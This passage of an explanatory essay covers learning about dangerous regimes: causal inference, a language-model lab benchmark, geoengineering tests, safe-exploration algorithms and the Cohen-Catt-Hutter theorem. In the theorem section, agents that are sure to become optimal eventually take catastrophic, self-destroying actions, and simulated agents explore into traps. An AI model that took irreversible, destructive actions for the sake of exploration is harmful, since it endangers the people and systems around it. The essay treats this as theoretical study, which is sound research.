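The records are identical in all three cases. Among the lakes found with X at 3, the average Y is 1.8 whichever story is true. About one lake in 740 has an X of 3 or more, so a large enough survey would contain plenty of them, and surveying more would not help. (The example depends on the normal distribution. If the effects are linear and the noise has some other shape, the direction of cause does leave traces in the data.)

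A safe intervention can settle whether phosphorus feeds the algae. Setting X to 0.5 gives an expected Y of 0.3 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic as before, about 120 lakes are enough to tell these apart with a 5% chance of error each way. Setting X to 3 would take only four lakes for the same accuracy. But the safe intervention doesn't show whether the effect stays proportional from 0.5 to 3, which is the extrapolation problem again.

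### How much observation can identify

Researchers often draw causal hypotheses as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the graphs X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y, X and Y are generally correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of M. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independences are *Markov equivalent*, and tests of independence can't distinguish between them, however much observational data there is.

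The graph X → M ← Y has a different pattern. Suppose fertiliser and warm weather both cause algae and are independent of each other. They are uncorrelated across all lakes, but among lakes full of algae, those with little fertiliser tend to be warm. A scientist who finds this pattern can learn from observation alone that both arrows point to algae, provided that no hidden cause produced the pattern.

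The causal hierarchy theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and co-authors, is more general. It concerns three levels of question: what we see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. For almost every causal model, meaning all but a set of measure zero, complete knowledge at one level does not determine all the answers at the next.

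The theorem concerns *all* the questions at the next level, and someone who has only the data and no causal assumptions. It does not prove that observation never reveals a causal effect, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. It is also a problem for the view that entry settles everything. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a drug in a trial, and half the patients die in each group. The drug may do nothing, or it may kill every patient who would have lived without it and save every patient who would have died. No trial of this kind, however large, can distinguish between these two possibilities.

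### When nobody has had the treatment

The main reply to the argument from identification is that causal assumptions often make experiments unnecessary. In a hospital, doctors give a drug to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, and half of all cases are severe. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, the figures are 50% and 30%. Overall, 58% of the treated recover and 70% of the untreated, so the drug looks harmful. *Adjustment* corrects this by averaging over the types of patient as they occur in the whole population:

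E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, and Z is the severity of the case. The corrected recovery rates are 70% with the drug and 55% without it. Nobody ran an experiment, but the calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery.

Judea Pearl's *do-calculus* extends this with three rules for turning expressions about interventions into expressions about observations, given a causal graph. The rules can sometimes handle even a hidden common cause. Suppose something unmeasured affects both a patient's dose and the harm, but the dose causes harm only through a blood marker that the hidden cause doesn't influence directly. One can then work out how the dose changes the marker and how the marker changes the harm, and combine the two.

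These methods need *positivity*, the condition that every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. If nobody has ever taken ten times the usual dose, the adjustment formula depends on the average outcome of a group with no members. Data from more patients on ordinary doses will not provide that average. The do-calculus example has the same problem, because nobody has measured the marker at that dose either.

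Analysts can use safe data to predict what happens in danger only by assuming a form for the law that governs both. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) tests this approach in a simulation with ten units of data and a target outside their range. When the true relation was linear, relying fully on a linear form gave the smallest error. When it was quadratic, the paper predicts that a little extrapolation would help and a lot would produce large errors. The case for entering a dangerous regime is therefore stronger where positivity fails than where only the direction of causation is in doubt.

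Indirect interventions can also help show which way causation runs. For example, a government can change how much fertiliser reaches the lakes, without setting the amount, by giving fertiliser vouchers to farmers chosen by lottery. If the vouchers raise fertiliser by 2 units on average and algae by 1, each unit of fertiliser adds half a unit of algae, as long as the effect is linear and the vouchers affect algae in no other way. This estimate is as good as one from an experiment over the range of fertiliser levels that the vouchers cover, but applying it to levels far above that range is still a guess.

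### AI systems that predict without the mechanism

A recent test shows that AI systems can predict well despite poor causal knowledge. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a simulated laboratory. Each model receives records of crystals with several properties, such as temperature and radiation, that influence one another through hidden equations. It can then change the properties of one crystal and observe the results. Finally, it must predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal that it can't experiment on, and state which properties affect which others.

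The test scores the causal graph by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. With six variables and observation alone, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, got the frequency right 92% of the time but scored 0.47 on the graph. When it could also experiment, its graph score rose to 0.80, but its accuracy on the frequency fell to 80%.

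The task explains why these results are consistent. The second crystal obeys the same equations as the first and nobody is interfering with it, so a good statistical fit can be enough. In a different set of runs, with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a hidden disturbance could shift the frequency, and accuracy fell from 48% to between 26% and 40%. An operator who judged such a system by its predictions under ordinary conditions would have had little warning of the drop.

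The test doesn't support a blanket preference for experiments, though. Models that could only intervene, with no observations to start from, did badly on both measures. Giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions raised its accuracy with four variables from 48% to 90% but made its causal graphs worse. Many failures came from stopping early. The models typically left about half of their experiments unused, and adding a single step that made GPT-5-mini check its theory against its own data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. The worlds in the test are also small and artificial, with three to seven variables and mostly linear equations, and none of the experiments is dangerous.

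### Whether anyone can test cooling the planet

Both arguments appear in a long dispute about *stratospheric aerosol injection*, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it would form reflective particles. In 2010 three climate scientists and the philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that nobody can test this without doing it at full scale. In The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, Bunzl contrasts the proposal with a vaccine, which doctors can try on one person without risk to others, and says "You can’t build a scale model of the atmosphere".

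"A Test for Geoengineering?" gives two main reasons why a small trial can't show what full-scale sulphur injection would do. First, sulphur that enters air already full of particles makes those particles grow, and larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight. A small release into clean air can't show how far this goes. Second, the effect of a small injection on the climate would be lost among ordinary variations in the weather. A useful test would therefore have to be large and last about a decade, and it might weaken the summer rains over Africa and Asia, on which more than two billion people depend for food and water.

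MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied with calculations from a climate model. They proposed switching a weaker cooling on and off every few years, so that its effect would stand out from slower changes. They estimated that a ten-year test, at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, would show with 90% confidence that the true response to a full doubling was no more than 1.5°C above the measured one.

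That is a loose limit, since the response in their model is only 2.2°C. An estimate accurate to within 25% would take several decades even with a much stronger test, and estimating the effect on rainfall in a single region would take longer still. Slow processes such as changes in ocean circulation would not show up at all. The reply also depends on the climate responding in proportion to the cooling, so that a test at a tenth of the strength produces a tenth of the effect. MacMynowski and colleagues found that this held well for global averages, though only in a model.

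They produced the cooling by dimming the model's sun, so they did not simulate how particles grow. The National Academies' *Volcanic Eruptions as Analogues for Albedo Modification* warns that such simulations omit stratospheric heating by the particles and can seriously distort the results. On balance, the reply seems right that a test short of full deployment would teach something. But MacMynowski and colleagues accept that their test could fairly be called a smaller-scale deployment.

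Full deployment would not bring quick answers either. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical classifier on existing simulations of five strategies that inject the sulphur at different latitudes but aim for the same global temperature. The classifier could reliably identify the strategy from the climate only 8 to 14 years after injection began, so someone who had deployed the wrong one might not find out from these measurements for a decade.

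Small experiments on single processes avoid most of the noise because they don't try to measure the climate. They can study how particles form and grow in the plume behind an aircraft. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presents a staged programme from Reflective, an organisation that plans research in this field. Models currently disagree by a factor of about two on how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would bring, and around 40% of that disagreement comes from how particles form and grow.

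Reflective estimates that outdoor releases totalling about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, together with related modelling, could cut the uncertainty about cooling per tonne by roughly 25%. Larger releases to track how the particles spread around the globe could cut it by about two-thirds. These are Reflective's forecasts for its own plan, but they suggest that the 2010 claim was too strong about the particles. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* estimates that the larger releases would cost $270 million to $1.14 billion. The next phase is cooling the planet while monitoring for unpredicted effects.

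Even small releases may not happen. In *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, Marcus describes two outdoor projects that ended after public opposition, one in Sweden in 2021 and one in California in 2024.

Large volcanic eruptions are a natural version of the large experiment. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree the next year. But the particles from an eruption are gone within a year or two, while a deployment would have to keep renewing them. *Climate Response to Volcano-like Pulse Versus Sustained Stratospheric Aerosol Forcing* compares the two in simulations. For the same amount of cooling, a short pulse reduced runoff from land about twice as much as a sustained layer did, according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo. Carnegie Science's *Geoengineering versus a volcano*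 explains that the land cools much faster than the ocean after an eruption, which disrupts rainfall in ways that a sustained layer would not.

MacMynowski and colleagues found a larger gap in their model. Over India, rainfall changed about six times as much per degree of cooling when the cooling came and went every two years as when it did so every 64 years. Anyone who judged a deployment by the rainfall after Pinatubo would therefore probably overestimate the damage to the monsoon. This correction comes from climate models. Eruptions can test how well those models simulate a brief pulse, but no eruption on record has tested them on a layer that stays up for decades.

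## A theorem that a learner sure to become optimal must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner certain to end up acting optimally in whatever world it is in will eventually try every course of action that stays open to it, including any that would destroy it. When safe data don't settle whether something is dangerous, other learners could leave the question open, but this kind can't.

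### The setting

The theorem belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* learns from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its *policy* is its rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. The *environment* is whatever produces the observations and rewards. It is never reset, so an agent that breaks something must continue from there.

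The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Cohen and colleagues allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward only by correctly labeling the current step number "prime" or "composite". Other environments in this class change their rules after a billion steps or contain inescapable traps.

The *value* of a policy is the total future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the value is

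V = (1 − γ) × E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the next reward and the factor 1 − γ makes the highest possible value 1. V* is the value of the best policy for the true environment, starting from the same point.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for a learning agent. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap V* − V between the optimal value and its own shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over the steps so far shrinks to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's chance of playing the worse machine must fall to zero. A weakly optimal agent may deliberately keep playing it forever, as long as the share of steps on which it does so shrinks to zero.

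Both standards compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present position. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because it has no better option than what it is already doing, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), which demonstrates such agents in software, advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". The usual alternative, *regret*, is stricter because it counts all the reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start, so it is surprising that even asymptotic optimality leads to destruction.

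### What the theorem covers

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and keeps passing a red lever. Each pull has a one in a thousand chance of blowing up the plant, with the agent inside. Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation recurs forever and some fixed plan, with a set number of steps, would cause the event from there with at least some fixed probability ε. The explosion meets this definition if the agent keeps returning to the lever forever, since the plan can be a single pull and ε can be 0.001. If no such situation and plan exist, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

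The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. For a weakly optimal agent, the result also requires the opportunities to be regular, meaning that they make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. If the agent passes the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the opportunities never end but are not regular, so a weakly optimal agent could leave the lever alone.

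The event can be harmful or harmless, and it can happen to the agent or to something else. The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem applies equally to the loss of a city's water supply.

### Why the agent can't leave the lever alone

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but he worried that he might be missing out on something enormous. The proof uses this worry to derive a contradiction.

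Suppose that a strongly optimal agent has pulled the lever twice without harm and will never pull it again, though it keeps passing the lever. Consider a second environment, identical to the true one except that a third pull brings the maximum reward forever after. A computer could simulate this environment too, so it is in the class and the agent must become optimal there. But since the agent never makes a third pull, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. Each time it passes the lever in the second environment, it forgoes a value of 1 for a value that the No Heaven assumption keeps below 1. The gap never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is strongly optimal.

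The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. If the imagined reward comes at the end of a plan of several steps, the agent must carry out the first step infinitely often, and by the same reasoning the first two, and so on up to the whole plan. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

If each pull destroys the plant with probability 0.001, the chance that it survives n pulls is 0.999ⁿ. This chance is 37% for a thousand pulls and about 0.005% for ten thousand, and it approaches zero as n grows.

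A thousand disappointing pulls can't rule out an environment in which the next one brings a reward, just as safe measurements of the lake couldn't rule out a law that changes outside the measured range. The agent doesn't have to think the reward likely either, because the guarantee covers every environment in the class, however improbable. In the cable example, the reason for entry was that the dangerous test had the highest expected information gain. Here the agent must pull the lever even if it is a poor test by that measure.

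### Destroyed or incapacitated

The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, in which case Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated". They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could never again do itself serious harm would have lost many ordinary abilities.

This is a reasonable gloss, but the theorem is broader. Destruction also becomes inaccessible if somebody removes the red lever and leaves everything else in place, or if the danger fades fast enough. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/4 on the first pull, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. An agent that pulls forever then survives with probability 1/2. Every pull carries some risk, but the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so the theorem doesn't require the disaster to happen.

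### Agents that explore by information gain

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal over all computable environments. A randomized policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and infinitely often if it runs forever. But this rule can miss rare opportunities. If the lever is within reach only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent will explore at those steps only once on average, however long it runs.

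The agents BayesExp and Inq instead use expected information gain to guide exploration. This is the same measure as for the cable, but here each hypothesis is a whole environment. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced, starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected gain from one exceeds a slowly falling threshold. During the burst it follows the plan with the highest expected gain. Otherwise it does what seems most rewarding. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal under certain conditions on how fast its horizon grows.

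Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), by Cohen, Catt and Hutter. It considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, its chance of taking the next action of an m-step expedition is the smaller of two numbers:

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

Here η is a constant that sets how curious the agent is. For a three-step expedition, the limit is 1/36 at each step. Inq decides afresh every time, so its chance of completing one this way is at most (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656. The odds are deliberately low because an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep losing a lot of reward. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its total chance of exploring goes to zero. Its value then approaches the optimum with probability 1, provided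 it doesn't become ever more farsighted.

The theorem therefore applies to both agents. With a fixed threshold, repeating a safe test of the cable had an expected gain of exactly zero. But some computable environments always remain in which the next pull of the lever turns out differently, so the expected gain may become tiny but doesn't reach zero. Cohen and colleagues add that both agents try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

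They also tested these agents on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into a trap. So did an agent using Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. An agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who knows where the traps are, did better. The agents' prior was narrow, with each cell either empty or holding a wall, a trap or a source of reward. The theorem needs a much wider class of environments, so these results show how the exploration rules behave in practice but are not evidence for the theorem.

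### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Most theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*. This means that from any state, a suitable policy can reach any other state with probability 1. An agent that blows up the plant can always get back to a working plant. Permanent destruction is then impossible by definition, and the theorem holds trivially, because the event was never accessible. (It would be odd to call every agent in such a world incapacitated.)

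Researchers have good reason to want an assumption like this. In the blind choice between Heaven and Hell, an agent that picks the wrong action loses reward at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that traps rule out slower growth even when the agent has only a finite number of environments to consider.

A less sweeping assumption is *recoverability*, from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). It concerns two agents, one that follows the worst policy up to some point and then switches to the best, and one that follows the best policy from the start. The difference between their values from that point on must shrink to zero as the switch comes later. This is still a strong requirement for an agent with the usual fixed discount factor, because the environment has to allow faster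 and faster recovery.

Cohen and colleagues object that wrongly assuming ergodicity is dangerous. An algorithm that wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse, but one that wrongly assumes it can undo every mistake may fail catastrophically. They compare the assumption to childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck. The comparison seems apt, and it also shows that the assumption requires somebody who already knows where the serious dangers are.

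### How far the theorem reaches

Asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit, so an agent could leave the lever alone for a million years and still satisfy the definition. Someone who runs a plant for thirty years therefore can't infer from the theorem that anything will go wrong in that time.

The theorem also depends on the class of environments. Its proof uses only environments in which a great reward can be found only by pulling the lever. A learner whose prior knowledge rules out these environments does not need to pull the lever, but ruling out others makes no difference.

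The proof can still apply when an agent only has to come close to the optimum. If its value must come within 0.1 of the best possible, the proof works wherever its value stays below 0.9, because the imagined reward of 1 is then more than 0.1 better. Kim and Lee (2026) use this relaxed standard in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the rewards that will follow each action without modelling the environment, and it acts at random at a constant rate. They prove that, under a technical condition on its predictor, its value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the optimum.

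For a distance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires a random action in at most one step in a thousand. With two actions, an agent exploring at that rate pulls the lever at least once in every 2,000 passes on average, so each pass carries at least a one in two million chance of an explosion. If the agent passes the lever for ever, the plant will blow up with probability 1. This follows from the constant randomness and doesn't depend on the No Heaven assumption.

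An agent that accepts a much larger shortfall can stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected value under a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simpler agent of the same type. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never starts giving 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. From then on, the agent's best choice is not to explore, although it will lose half the available reward forever if the second action later starts giving 1.

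*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring eternal punishment. The paper suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to fix AIXI's failure to become optimal. But exploration that fixes this in every environment brings back the danger in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

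Later work has mostly changed the question by letting the agent ask for help. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent's added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero as the time horizon grows. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets or the assumption that mistakes can be undone. The guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor, who may be far from optimal, so the agent doesn't need to try the lever unless the mentor would.

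## The view that prior knowledge can replace entry

The agent that had to keep pulling the red lever knew almost nothing about its world, but people who face a real danger usually know more. They may know that a slightly larger dose has only a slightly larger effect, or that a fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. If such knowledge is true on both sides of a threshold, people can use it to learn about the dangerous side from what they observe on the safe side.

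### Growing a safe set from the inside

*Safe exploration* is the branch of machine learning that builds algorithms on this idea. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, one of the branch's best-known algorithms. The learner can adjust some setting x, such as the position of electrodes on an injured spinal cord. Each setting has an unknown *safety margin*, and the learner must never test an unsafe setting, meaning one whose margin is negative. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and then enlarges its *safe set*, the settings it can currently certify as safe from its data and assumptions.

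SafeOpt begins by turning noisy readings into confidence bounds. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to smooth curves, supplies a best estimate μ(x) of the margin at each setting and a standard deviation σ(x). The lower bound is

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

and the upper bound adds βσ(x) instead. The multiplier β has to be large enough that the true margin lies between the bounds everywhere with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

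The algorithm also needs a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. If the margin at x is at least ℓ(x), then at a distance d from x it is at least ℓ(x) − Ld. SafeOpt therefore certifies a new setting if

ℓ(x) − Ld ≥ 0

for some x already in the safe set. It then chooses its next test from inside the safe set. The candidates are settings where a good result would certify new ones, and settings that might turn out to be the best. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds, updates the bounds and repeats the whole procedure.

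Suppose that the managers of a lake can measure how far its algae are below the level that kills the fish, and that this margin falls by at most 2 for each unit of fertiliser. Today the margin is 1. It cannot reach zero within 0.5 units, so they can safely add that much. They do so and measure a margin of 0.8, which certifies another 0.4 units. If the margin there is 0.3, they can add another 0.15. (The example ignores noise and assumes that the algae respond before the next measurement.)

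At each step the managers go where nobody has been before, but the limit on the slope lets them know beforehand that it is safe. A limit of 2 rules out the rival law for the lake, which agreed with every safe measurement and then bent upwards, because that law has a slope of 11 at x = 2.

The method works only if the margin can be measured, though. An engineer who can observe only whether a cable holds or breaks can't tell how much more load it could have held. To estimate that, the engineer needs something measurable, such as the cable's stretch, that changes steadily as the breaking point approaches.

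Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode setting is often painful. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the settings within its reach, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose an unsafe one. But they had used data from those stimulations to fit the Gaussian process, so some of the prior knowledge came from experiments already done on rats, apparently including painful ones.

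### Where the safe set stops

Suppose the lake's margin is 1 and actually falls by 1 per unit of fertiliser, so the fish die after one more unit. With a limit of 2, each step covers half of the remaining distance. Ten steps cover 99.9% of the original distance, and no number of steps crosses the boundary. With a more cautious limit of 10, ten steps would cover only 65%. Noise stops expansion sooner. If the lower bound is always 0.1 below the true margin, the managers stop 0.1 units short of the boundary.

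This seems to be an exception to the thesis. The managers can find out almost exactly how much fertiliser the lake will take without killing any fish. They don't learn what the lake is like beyond that point, or whether it would recover. With noisy readings, they can't be sure that the danger exists, because the margin might level off just above zero.

SafeOpt also cannot cross a dangerous gap. Say that a robot's controller works at low settings and at high ones, but makes the robot fall at the settings in between. If the limit is correct, a margin of m means that the nearest unsafe setting is at least m/L away, and SafeOpt never certifies anything further away than that. No step can therefore carry it past the near edge of the gap, however good the settings on the far side are. (If the controller has several settings, there may be a way round.)

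*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets across such gaps by relying on the time a robot takes to fall. The robot first learns, within the safe set, from which positions a backup controller can rescue it. It then tries settings from anywhere in the range and switches to the backup when it reaches the edge of those positions. The paper demonstrates the method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. The method relies partly on prior knowledge and partly on brief entry, since some of the settings would end in failure if they ran for longer. It wouldn't help with a cable that snaps without warning.

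Everything so far depends on the assumed limit being high enough. If the lake's managers assume a limit of 2 and the true limit is 4, a margin of 1 still seems to certify 0.5 units as safe, but the margin there may be −1. The managers could then kill the fish even though their arithmetic is correct. They can't simply measure the limit first because, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out, estimating it takes tests that must already be safe.

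The multiplier β can be wrong too. In the theory, it is calculated from the *RKHS norm* of the unknown curve, which roughly measures how much the curve wiggles. In practice, programmers have usually used a constant such as 2. The 2024 paper shows what can happen as a result, using 10,000 runs of each of three versions of SafeOpt on the same artificial curve.

| How the algorithm set its confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
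| --- | --- |
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with the RKHS norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated, with the correct RKHS norm | 0 |

The two calculated versions were supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs. The experimenters had taken the slope limit from the curve itself and added 10%, so it did not cause the 2,862 failures. Guessing a very high norm does not solve the problem, because it can make the bounds so wide that the algorithm gets stuck. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound the norm from what they usually know. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) likewise says that most algorithms fix the multiplier and so lose their guarantees in practice.

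Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends on two numbers an engineer can interpret, the slope limit L and the largest possible measurement error E. After measuring a margin of y at one setting, it certifies every setting at a distance d for which y − E − Ld ≥ 0. If both numbers are right, it never makes an unsafe test, however bad its statistical model is. They suggest taking L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The algorithm still needs a true assumption, but it uses one that engineers can debate in place of one that nobody can check.

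### Safe tests of unsafe places

SafeOpt chooses the candidate whose own margin is most uncertain, which may not be the test that reveals most about settings outside the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) uses expected information gain instead. For each pair of a safe test x and another setting z, its algorithm calculates how much a reading at x is expected to reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then runs the test at x from the pair with the largest expected reduction. For the cable, the same measure favoured a test with an even chance of disaster. Here z may well have an even chance of being unsafe, but the algorithm tests only x, which is in the safe set.

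How much the algorithm learns about z from a reading at x depends on how strongly the margins at the two points are correlated. Suppose z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and readings have no noise. By the paper's approximation, the reading at x then yields 0.55 bits about z if the correlation is 0.9, but only 0.13 bits if it is 0.5 and 0.005 bits if it is 0.1. The Gaussian process determines the correlation, which usually fades with distance. A learner that assumes longer-range correlations will infer more from each safe test, but it will make worse mistakes if those correlations don't exist.

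Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set ever stops growing, the uncertainty inside it shrinks towards zero, but they don't prove that the set grows as far as it could. On 100 random two-dimensional functions, their method enlarged the safe set at least as efficiently as a SafeOpt variant did with any slope limit they tried. But they also fixed the multiplier at 2 in all their experiments, and they acknowledge that this protects each test separately, not the whole series. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) extends the method to problems where the learner must also find the best setting.

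Learning about every setting can be wasteful. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) let an ordinary, possibly unsafe algorithm propose what to try next. Their algorithm then runs safe tests until it can certify the proposal or reject it. If the lake's managers only want to know whether they can add 0.3 units, they don't need to find out what amount would start killing the fish.

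### Cars and drones

The controller of a moving car cannot pause between steps the way the managers of a lake can. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a set of models of how the vehicle might respond to its controls. The method accepts only plans that are safe under every model in the set and that end in a region known to be safe. Among these, it prefers a plan that would lead somewhere informative according to at least one of the models. The vehicle then either gets there and collects useful data, or ends up somewhere else, which is also useful because it shows that the model was wrong.

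Prajapat and colleagues tested this on models of a racing car and of a drone in turbulent air, with ten runs of each. They measured how far each method fell short of a controller that knew the dynamics exactly. Their method's total shortfall was about a tenth of that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored first and performed afterwards. They also prove that the method learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time and, with high probability, stays safe throughout. But the proof covers only plans connected to the starting point by a continuous path of safe plans. They note that a learner can't hope to discover the others without running plans that may be unsafe.

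*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete policy for choosing actions that is cautious but mediocre. Its algorithm, SOOPER, has a budget for harm. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then let the cautious policy take over. It goes ahead only if that estimate plus the harm so far stays within the budget. With a budget of 10 and harm so far of 4, it takes the action if the estimate is 5, but hands over to the cautious policy at once if the estimate is 7.

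Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, using a cautious policy from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of that policy and always stayed within its budget. This is impressive for a fast machine with delays in its steering and sensors. However, the guarantee covers average harm, so a single run could still go badly. Wendl and colleagues list stricter guarantees for particular states as future work.

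Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for such assumptions. Once a learner has the largest zone it can guarantee is safe under its current model, it can enlarge that zone only if data from inside change the model of what lies outside, which requires some assumption of continuity. Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest safe zone for the current model and the least uncertain model for the current zone, until neither improves. On standard control tasks, it reached that point within a few rounds without violating a safety constraint. Where this process ends depends on prior knowledge, and a learner with weak assumptions may barely expand its initial zone.

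### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physical theory is a much stronger kind of prior knowledge than a slope limit. During the Second World War, physicists working on the first nuclear weapons considered whether an explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and release enough heat to fuse the nitrogen around it. Entering that regime would have killed everyone, because the reaction would have spread across the whole atmosphere.

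Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave the best-known answer in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). A fusion reaction can spread through air only if a heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy as they pass close to nuclei, and much of this radiation escapes. The report compares the two rates at different temperatures and finds that the losses are always greater.

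Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the report assumes a rate far higher than its authors thought likely. Like the lake's managers, they needed only a bound on the safe side of the true value. The ratio of energy losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 116 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could have heated a large volume of air to anywhere near that temperature, and the report describes another form of energy loss that would add to the margin.

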